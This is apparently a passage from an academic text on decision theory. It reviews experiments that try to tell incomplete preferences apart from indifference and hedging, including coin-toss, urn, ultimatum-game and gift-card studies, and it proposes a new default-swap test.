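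The result is strong evidence that most people did not regard their mixture as the best available option, but weaker evidence that their choices were noisy. When Adeney kept people's actual odds from the first part and randomised only their answers in the second, 68.5 per cent of the random answers for the first slider group fitted noisy choice, only about seven percentage points fewer than the real answers. When people knew that their mixtures would return, more of them behaved as if they had a taste for mixing, and the proportion was above chance. Some people in the other groups may not have recognised their own mixtures.

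Like noisy choice, a theory of deliberate randomisation also predicts this pattern. Shi and colleagues apply Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki's formula to the probabilities of the two options on the screen. An agent who follows it deliberately gives the better option more than half of the weight, so she would favour the first gamble in both parts, as would someone who makes mistakes. The 75.7 per cent may therefore include people who meant to randomise, which would fit the use of a slider better than repeated mistakes would.

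Adeney also allowed people to leave a question unanswered and accept a random mixture they couldn't see. In the first slider group, they did so for only 8.7 per cent of the first set of questions. After leaving a question blank, they still answered the related question in the second part 76 per cent of the time. He takes this as a sign that uncertainty about preferences explains little of the mixing. But he grants that his measure probably misses some of this uncertainty, because people tend to prefer answering a question to skipping it. An agent with a gap in its preferences may also want to influence the odds rather than leave the question blank.

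### Lotteries over certain outcomes

Fewer experiments have offered lotteries between sure outcomes. In one by Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher, people could keep €7.50, give themselves and another person €5 each, or toss a coin between the two options. About a third randomised. When both options (money and a mug) benefited only the participant, the proportion fell to 6 per cent. Miao and Zhong let people randomise between two ways of dividing money with someone else, and about half did. In a field experiment by Zhang and Zhong, potential donors gave 20 per cent more if they could toss a coin to decide which charity received the money.

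The low figure for money and a mug is expected if a lottery over two certain outcomes is no better than its prizes. But many people may have found that choice easy, and if so, the figure shows little about people who cannot choose. The higher figures come from choices that affect someone else, where fairness gives people a reason to want a lottery, as it does for Machina's mother.

People also randomise between sure outcomes even when the choice is very easy. Rehbeck and Stelnicki's participants, for example, gave some chance to the smaller of two sums of money. A tester who has people set odds with a slider should therefore also ask whether they would pay for those odds.

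Qiu and Ong (2017), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, did this with the *ultimatum game*. A proposer offers a receiver a division of €20. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way, and if she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. An offer of €4 puts her in conflict between two certain results, having €4 or refusing to be treated unfairly.

The experiment had three stages:

1. The receiver said whether she would accept or reject each possible offer, from an equal split down to nothing.
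2. She set her chance of accepting each offer, in steps of 10 per cent.
3. For one randomly selected offer, she said how much she would pay, up to €2, to use the chance she had set instead of her original answer.

Expected utility theory predicts that she will pay nothing. Qiu and Ong show that prospect theory and rank-dependent utility theory, which distorts probabilities much as Buchak's rule does, make the same prediction. In each of these theories, a lottery with two certain prizes is worth the worse prize plus some fraction of the difference between them, so it can't be worth more than the better prize.

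In the first version, more than 90 per cent of the 100 participants randomised, and they did so for about half of the possible divisions. They also took longer over these decisions than when they set the chance at 0 or 100 per cent. Qiu and Ong think people who were merely indifferent would have decided quickly, since neither option was worse and their time was valuable.

A larger version had 192 participants, of whom 96 were receivers. Of these, 83 randomised for at least two offers. Their odds also changed sensibly with the offer. The median chance of accepting was 10 per cent for an offer of €3, 30 per cent for €4, 60 per cent for €5 and 80 per cent for €7. The amounts they would pay depended on the odds they had set for the selected offer:

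| Chance of accepting | Receivers | Would pay to use it | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30% | 19 | 13 | €0.20 |
| 40 to 60% | 10 | 9 | €0.80 |
| 70 to 90% | 18 | 9 | €0.10 |
| 0 or 100% | 49 | 4 | Would not use it even for free |

This rules out indifference as the explanation for most of those who randomised. It also makes it unlikely that they set their odds carelessly, although the group willing to pay the most had only ten people. Caution about risky prizes cannot explain their choices either, because there were no risky prizes.

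Qiu and Ong take the payments as strong evidence of indecision. They suggest that the receiver has one utility function for money and another for fairness, and that she chooses cautiously in light of both, much as Nadia does when she scores each option by its worst result. Without this caution, a gap in her preferences would give her no reason to pay.

Alternatively, she may have no gap. Perhaps she thinks that a proposer who keeps €15 deserves some risk of losing it, but not the certainty. A 60 per cent chance of accepting would then be the measured punishment she wants, so she would pay for it. Excluding this explanation would require a similar experiment with two certain outcomes that are hard to compare and affect nobody else.

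### Do people reject a coin toss in hard choices?

Some philosophers have thought that people's attitudes to tossing a coin distinguish hard choices from ties. Peter Schaber claimed in 1994 that we would readily toss a coin to choose between two exactly equal options, but find it inappropriate when they are only roughly equal. Chang holds that a coin toss is inappropriate in hard choices, whatever people think, because an agent should commit herself to one option and so make it her own.

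In *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) tested Schaber's claim on 146 people online. Each participant named two drinks, two events or two courses of study, neither of which seemed better to them. Reuter and Messerli then applied a 5 per cent discount to one of the two. They counted the original options as equal if the discount made that option better than the other, and the choice as hard if it made no difference. Finally, they asked whether tossing a coin would be an appropriate way to decide. The options were certain but hypothetical.

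| | Approved of the coin: equal options | Approved of the coin: hard choice |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 21 of 33 | 11 of 21 |
| Events | 18 of 24 | 11 of 14 |
| Courses | 14 of 25 | 15 of 29 |
| All | 53 of 82 (65%) | 37 of 64 (58%) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and reversing the order of the last two questions didn't change this. A majority approved of the coin even in hard choices, so disapproval of the coin can't identify a choice as hard. But with so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

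The sorting of participants is a more serious problem. In a companion experiment with the same scenarios, Reuter and Messerli took 64 people whose choice they had counted as hard and asked them to compare the discounted option with the same option at full price. Of these, 38 said that the discounted one was no better. Sweetening can reveal a gap only if the agent wants the bonus, so some of the "hard" choices may have been ties between options whose prices people didn't care about. The problem is smallest for courses of study, where most people wanted the discount. There the two groups differed by only four percentage points.

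An agent who satisfies Independence prefers neither option to the coin, whether she has a tie or a gap, so it should not surprise us that people approve of the coin in both cases. People can also approve of a coin without preferring it, and Reuter and Messerli didn't ask whether people would rather toss than choose.

The importance of the decision made a much clearer difference. Reuter and Messerli asked another 161 people to imagine that they would live in one of two countries and couldn't choose between them. For a one-year stay, 62 of 83 (75 per cent) approved of a coin toss, compared with 39 of 78 (50 per cent) for a 25-year stay. One participant in the earlier experiment objected, "Courses decide your future, you really can't be leaving to luck". Reuter and Messerli suggest that the need to identify with a decision, on which Chang's argument depends, comes from the decision's importance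 rather than its difficulty.

If they are right, experiments with drinks and small sums may overstate how many people would toss a coin over a career. But there is some evidence from real decisions that some people would. A German clearing house for university admissions required applicants to submit several rankings of universities at once, and only one, selected at random, would count. Dwenger and her co-authors found that 14 per cent of applicants submitted inconsistent rankings even when they had no strategic reason to. Levitt offered people a coin toss to settle difficult decisions in their own lives, and they tended to do what the coin said, although people who accept such an offer are probably more willing than most to leave things to chance.

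## Experiments that separate indecision from indifference and hedging

People who toss a coin in an experiment may be indifferent between the options, unable to compare them, or *hedging*, which means liking the mixture because it lowers their exposure to a bad result. A single toss looks the same in all three cases, so experimenters need to look for patterns across several answers.

### One list and three explanations

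Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, gave people a list of 21 choices between two urns. Each urn holds 100 balls, each red or black. A participant names her winning colour and gets €15 if a ball of that colour is drawn from the urn she chose. She knows the mix of colours in Urn A, which changes by five balls from row to row, so her chance of winning with it runs from zero to 100 per cent. Urn B is the same in every row, but she doesn't know its mix, because a colleague of the experimenters filled it as he liked and sealed it. In each row she can also take a middle option, which leaves the choice of urn to a fair random device.

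Suppose Nadia takes part and thinks her chance of winning with Urn B could be anything from 10 to 90 per cent. The rows in which she tosses depend on how she uses that range.

| What Nadia does | Urn A's chance of winning in the rows where she may toss |
|---|---|
| Settles on a single figure of 50% for Urn B | 50% only |
| Counts Urn B at its lowest chance | 10% only |
| Hedges, by the formula below | 25% to 40% (4 rows) |
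| Can't compare the urns, and tosses when stuck | 15% to 85% (15 rows) |

If she settles on 50 per cent for Urn B, the urns tie in one row. If she follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and uses Urn B's lowest possible chance, 10 per cent, they also tie in one row. Tossing doesn't help her in the other rows, because she values the toss at the average of Urn A's chance and 10 per cent, which is never more than the higher of the two.

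But someone with complete preferences could also toss several times. Suppose Nadia values an option by multiplying its lowest chance of winning by its highest and taking the square root, much as Machina's mother multiplied her children's utilities. She then values Urn B at √(0.1 × 0.9), or 30 per cent. In the row where Urn A also offers 30 per cent, the toss gives her a chance between 20 and 60 per cent. She values that at √(0.2 × 0.6), or about 35 per cent, so she prefers the toss to both urns.

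If she has a gap, she can't rank the urns in any row where Urn A's chance falls inside her range. She may still name an urn in some of those rows, and her answers would then understate the gap. Tossing a coin in several rows therefore doesn't distinguish hedging from incomparability.

### Refusing to pay for the toss

About half of Cettolin and Riedl's participants tossed the coin in more than one row. Cettolin and Riedl used 33 further lotteries to test whether participants hardly distinguished a 40 per cent chance from a 60 per cent chance, which would make several rows look like ties. They found some of this tendency, but not enough to explain the tosses. In another version, people compared gambles with known chances to a safe payment, and hardly anyone tossed more than once. General carelessness would have produced repeated tosses there too.

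Cettolin and Riedl (2019) added a second experiment to *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* to separate hedging from incomplete preferences. They measured how much people would pay to randomise and counted a price of zero as a sign of incomplete preferences. If Nadia is hedging, she gains almost five percentage points by tossing in the row where Urn A offers 30 per cent, which is worth about 70 cents when the prize is €15. If her preferences are incomplete, she has no reason to pay.

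Of the participants who had tossed repeatedly, about half behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, and about a third as if they had a taste for randomising. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. If the repeat tossers in the two experiments were alike, incomplete preferences would explain the repeated tossing of roughly a quarter of all participants.

A price of zero is not a very reliable sign of a gap. In the row where Urn A offers 40 per cent, Nadia the hedger values the toss at less than five cents and might not bother to pay for it. The test also relies on an undecided person still having no preference, whereas Qiu and Ong assumed that she becomes cautious and will pay for the mixture.

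The middle option's label, "I am indifferent between the two urns," was also a problem. Cettolin and Riedl wanted neutral wording, but a careful person who couldn't compare the urns might have avoided the option because the label was false for her.

Others may toss without much thought. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, showed 113 people pairs of lines and paid them more for choosing a longer line. The participants knew that one line was always longer, yet 92 of them left the choice to a computerised coin flip at least once. When the lines differed by a single pixel, participants used the coin flip in 19 per cent of trials. They were also inconsistent. Each person saw each pair five times with the coin flip available. There were 518 cases in which someone used it at least once for a pair, but they used it all five times in only three of those cases. Some repeated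 tosses on a list may likewise come from momentary impressions, although the version with a safe payment suggests that these weren't the main reason for the tosses between urns.

### What complete preferences allow

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) work out bounds on the answers that people with complete preferences could give, then count the answers outside them. This means they don't have to say how an undecided person behaves.

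The participants, 218 undergraduates at the University of Toronto, saw two shapes in each of 12 rounds and bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. They answered three questions per round. In the first two, one for each shape, they stated what known chance of winning the prize was as good as a bet on that shape. They could give a single figure or a range. If one of these questions counted for payment, the computer drew a lottery with a random chance of winning. A participant got the lottery if its chance was above her range, the bet if it was below, and a coin toss between the two if it was inside. In the third question, she chose one of the two bets or set the odds of getting each.

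Suppose Nadia answers "45 to 55 per cent" for both shapes. This looks modest enough, but it doesn't fit complete and convex preferences:

1. At the top of her range, she takes a toss between a 55 per cent lottery and the left bet, when she could have had the lottery itself. If her preferences are complete, the toss is at least as good to her as the lottery.
2. The same is true of a toss between a 55 per cent lottery and the right bet.
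3. If her preferences are also convex, an even mixture of the two tosses is at least as good as a 55 per cent lottery.
4. That mixture gives her the lottery half the time, and otherwise one of the two bets at random. A random bet wins exactly half the time, whichever shape is larger. Her overall chance of winning is therefore ½ × 55 + ½ × 50 = 52.5 per cent.
5. So a 52.5 per cent chance of the prize would have to be at least as good to her as a 55 per cent chance of it, which is absurd.

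More generally, if u(L) and u(R) are the upper ends of the two ranges, complete and convex preferences require

½ × [(u(L) + u(R))/2 + ½] ≥ the smaller of u(L) and u(R).

The argument requires only a weak form of transitivity, and it holds however much people hedge. Many theories of choice with unknown probabilities, including Gilboa and Schmeidler's, imply a stricter bound, under which the two upper ends add up to at most 100 per cent. In rounds where people gave a range, they added up to 126 per cent on average.

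People mixed the two bets in 63 per cent of rounds. Halevy and colleagues divide those rounds as follows:

| Answers in the round | Likely reason for mixing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% for each bet | Indifference | 32% |
| Other answers that fit complete, convex preferences | Hedging | 38% |
| Answers that don't fit them | Incomparability | 30% |

They regard the last figure as a lower bound, because someone with gaps may give answers that happen to fit complete preferences. The figure could also be too high, because confused or inconsistent answers are counted in the same row of the table. Of the rounds in which people gave a range, 82 per cent passed the test on the ranges alone, but only 57 per cent also fitted the answer to the third question. For example, someone who gives the right shape a range of 45 to 70 per cent and then puts everything on it falls outside the bounds,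 because the range starts below 50. Much of the count therefore depends on people answering all three questions from the same stable preferences.

Halevy and colleagues offer two replies to this. Three rounds were meant to have an obvious right answer. Excluding those rounds, and everyone who got any of them wrong, lowers the proportion of people who fell outside the bounds at least once from 73 to 62 per cent. People also spent more time adjusting their answers in rounds where they fell outside the bounds, so they probably weren't rushing.

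The best evidence that the experiments measured more than confusion comes from two pairs of shapes with almost the same areas. One pair was squares, which people can compare by side length, and the other was rectangles, which differ in both length and width.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Gave exactly 50% for both bets | 50% | 18% |
| Gave at least one range | 32% | 54% |
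| Answers outside complete, convex preferences | 19% | 28% |

People were about equally good at finding the larger square and the larger rectangle, but they tended to treat the squares as a tie and to give ranges for the rectangles. We would expect this if gaps arise from having to weigh several features against each other, as Nadia does with her jobs. But unlike her choice, the comparison of rectangles has a factual answer. Everyone wanted the same prize, so the experiment can only detect gaps that come from uncertain beliefs.

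Bewley's theory fit the results fairly well. On this theory, someone who thinks the left shape has a 40 to 70 per cent chance of being larger should give the right shape 30 to 60 per cent, so the four figures average 50. In rounds with a range, the average was within one percentage point of 50 about half the time. Halevy and colleagues warn that they didn't design the experiment to test a particular theory of incomplete preferences.

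### Leaving a question open

A more direct method is to let people say that they don't know. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people in the United States, recruited online, to make 50 comparisons between gambles. The payouts depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $9 if it wasn't a verb and $11 if it was, while another paid $14 if it wasn't and $2 if it was. For each pair, participants could rank the first gamble higher, rank the second higher, rank them exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2".

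Nielsen and Rigotti told people that an algorithm would learn from their rankings and use them to choose between two other gambles for them. The algorithm would ignore any question they answered with "don't know". People who had a preference could therefore improve the algorithm's choice by stating it, and people who had none could avoid distorting that choice. If the experimenters had instead paid out one of the two gambles at random after a "don't know", people might have given that answer to hedge.

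Only about 3 per cent of all answers were "don't know", though 39 per cent of participants gave that answer at least once, and those who did gave it 3.3 times on average. They took longest over the questions they answered this way, which suggests that they weren't just skipping them.

The incentives are the weak point, because participants knew little about the algorithm and nothing guaranteed that honest answers would serve them best. Halevy and colleagues add that someone who strictly prefers a mixture can't enter this preference into the algorithm. She might well choose "don't know" as the nearest answer, even though her preferences are complete. However, when Nielsen and Rigotti asked people why they had given that answer, 75 per cent said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and another 17 per cent said they didn't know how to compare them.

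The same people also made all the comparisons with only the first two answers available. Their rankings were then intransitive much more often, and the questions they had earlier left open or called a tie can explain about a third of the violations of transitivity. Between the two versions, 95 per cent of participants reversed at least one clear preference. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret this as incompleteness that people reveal indirectly.

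One reversal in 50 questions is weak evidence for that reading. If a person's two answers disagreed by accident 5 per cent of the time, she would have about a 92 per cent chance of at least one reversal. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that reversals were concentrated on the questions to which other people answered "don't know". This shows that those questions were hard, but people also make more mistakes on hard questions.

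### Choosing between goods

The options in these three designs are gambles, but *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) uses goods that people get for certain. The goods were six pairs of gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, restaurants and a bookshop, with each pair worth £20. Participants saw 50 menus of two to four pairs and could select as many pairs as they liked from each. If a menu counted for payment, participants who had selected only some of its pairs could take one of those, and participants who had selected all of them received one at random.

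This gives people a way to report a tie. If Nadia selects everything, she might get the coffee when she prefers the bookshop cards, but she loses nothing if she is indifferent. Participants selected both items on 16 per cent of the two-item menus, and 71 per cent of the 138 people in the analysis selected everything at least once. Of the 138, 100 came close to maximising utility, and 83 of those had at least one tie in their rankings.

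When people have to select something, though, someone who cannot decide may also select every option. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) therefore includes both a forced-choice and a free-choice treatment. In the free-choice treatment, people may avoid or delay the choice at a small expected cost. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to bear that cost, because she can select every option and accept whichever she gets. Across the two treatments, about 55 per cent of people behaved approximately as one of three models predicts. This figure does not estimate how common incomplete preferences are, because only two of the models allow them and the third is ordinary utility maximisation.

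Delay is an ambiguous sign of indecision, since people may also be waiting for information or keeping their options open. In an earlier experiment, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues compared forced and unforced choices between goods and found that people were more consistent when they could defer. They described some participants as "hesitant/not-yet-rational", which may mean that these people would have formed a preference with more time to think. Indecision that ends after ten minutes' thought is not much like Nadia's, which remains after two weeks.

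### Why the estimates differ

| Experiment | Sign of a gap | People | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cettolin and Riedl | Tosses repeatedly but won't pay to toss | About a quarter | |
| Halevy and colleagues | Answers fit no complete, convex preferences | 73% at least once | About 21% of rounds |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Says "don't know" | 39% at least once | About 3% of comparisons |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Reverses a clear preference | 95% at least once | |

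The proportions of people who show signs of indecision are hard to compare, because people are more likely to show a sign "at least once" when they answer more questions. What counts as a sign matters even more. Nielsen and Rigotti's two figures come from the same people and the same gambles, and they differ mainly because one counts people who admit they are stuck and the other counts people who choose inconsistently. The first misses people who guess instead of admitting they are stuck, and the second includes people who make a mistake.

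The experiments seem to disagree about whether unknown probabilities make people indecisive. Cettolin and Riedl found that people tossed repeatedly when the urn was unknown but almost never did so when the chances were known. Nielsen and Rigotti found that people who were certain of their beliefs said "don't know" nearly as often as people who weren't (36 against 43 per cent), and that telling participants the true probability made little difference. They concluded that gaps in preferences come mainly from tastes, here people's uncertainty about how much risk they want to take.

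The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. A person who is stuck 3 per cent of the time would be stuck in less than one row of a 21-row list on average, and Cettolin and Riedl looked only for people who tossed a coin in several rows. Both urns also offered the same €15 or nothing, so the choice involved no conflict of tastes. In the gambles about the word of the day, people chose between a higher payout and a safer one, and most may have had a rough idea of how often the word is a verb.

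When Nielsen and Rigotti made the options more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who said "don't know" at least once rose from 39 to 76 per cent. Goods might also raise that share, because they differ in more ways than sums of money do. Gift cards are a weak test of this because people can use them almost like cash.

### A direct default test

None of these designs runs the default test on certain outcomes, because none asks people who already own one good whether they would give it up for a lottery over two others. Gerasimou's free-choice treatment comes closest. If selecting everything in that treatment means receiving a random item, someone who delays has turned down a lottery over the menu. But by delaying she keeps the chance to choose from the same menu later, not a third good.

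An experimenter could run the test with three goods: A is £60 in restaurant vouchers, B is £60 in book vouchers, and D is £25 of each. Every participant starts with D, the status quo, and keeps it unless she asks to swap. Suppose Nadia, a participant, has two ways of weighing these goods. In one, each pound of restaurant vouchers counts double, and in the other, each pound of book vouchers does.

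| | A | B | D | Toss between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals count double | 120 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Books count double | 60 | 120 | 75 | 90 |

She can't compare D with A or with B, but under Independence she prefers the toss to D. The experimenter should vary D, because the test works on her only if D contains between £20 and £30 of each voucher. If D contained less, she would accept A or B outright, and if it contained more, she would refuse the toss.

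To exclude ties and a taste for mixing, the experimenter could charge £1 for the toss and give some participants A instead of D to start with. If nobody swaps without a preference for doing so, except perhaps between exact ties, the predictions are:

| Participant's attitude | D for A | D for B | D for the toss, for £1 | A for the toss, for £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks D first, and A and B equal | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
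| Finds all three equal | Either | Either | Keeps | Keeps |
| Ranks D above A and B, with a taste for mixing | Keeps | Keeps | Swaps | Swaps |
| Has gaps and satisfies Independence | Keeps | Keeps | Swaps | Keeps |
| Has gaps and follows Negative Dominance | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

Only one attitude in the table leads someone to swap D for the toss and refuse the other three swaps. The first and last rows are the same, but the experimenter can tell those two attitudes apart by offering D to people who start with A. People who rank D first will take it, while people with gaps will keep A.

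A person who wants to avoid blame could make the same choices as the fourth row, because nobody will blame her for keeping the A she was given. The experimenter could identify her by replacing the coin with a stranger's choice, as with Nadia and the recruiter.

If experimenters pay people for one of their answers chosen at random, as most do, someone who agrees to swap D for A and also D for B could make her own lottery out of the two answers. To prevent this, experimenters could divide people at random into three large groups and ask each group a single question. If everyone had complete preferences and satisfied outcome dominance, anyone willing to pay for the toss would also accept A or B. The share who pay for the toss could then be no larger than the shares who accept A and B added together, apart from chance differences between the groups. If 15 per cent accepted A, 15 per cent accepted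 B and 50 per cent paid for the toss, at least 20 per cent must have gaps in their preferences or a reason to like the toss itself.

The goods would need careful selection. If people are as rarely stuck as Nielsen and Rigotti's participants were, most sets of three goods will contain an easy comparison, and the experiment will find nothing. The experimenter could first have people compare many goods and mark the pairs they can't rank, then use those pairs to build each person's test a week later. The delay would also show which pairs people had only hesitated over at first.
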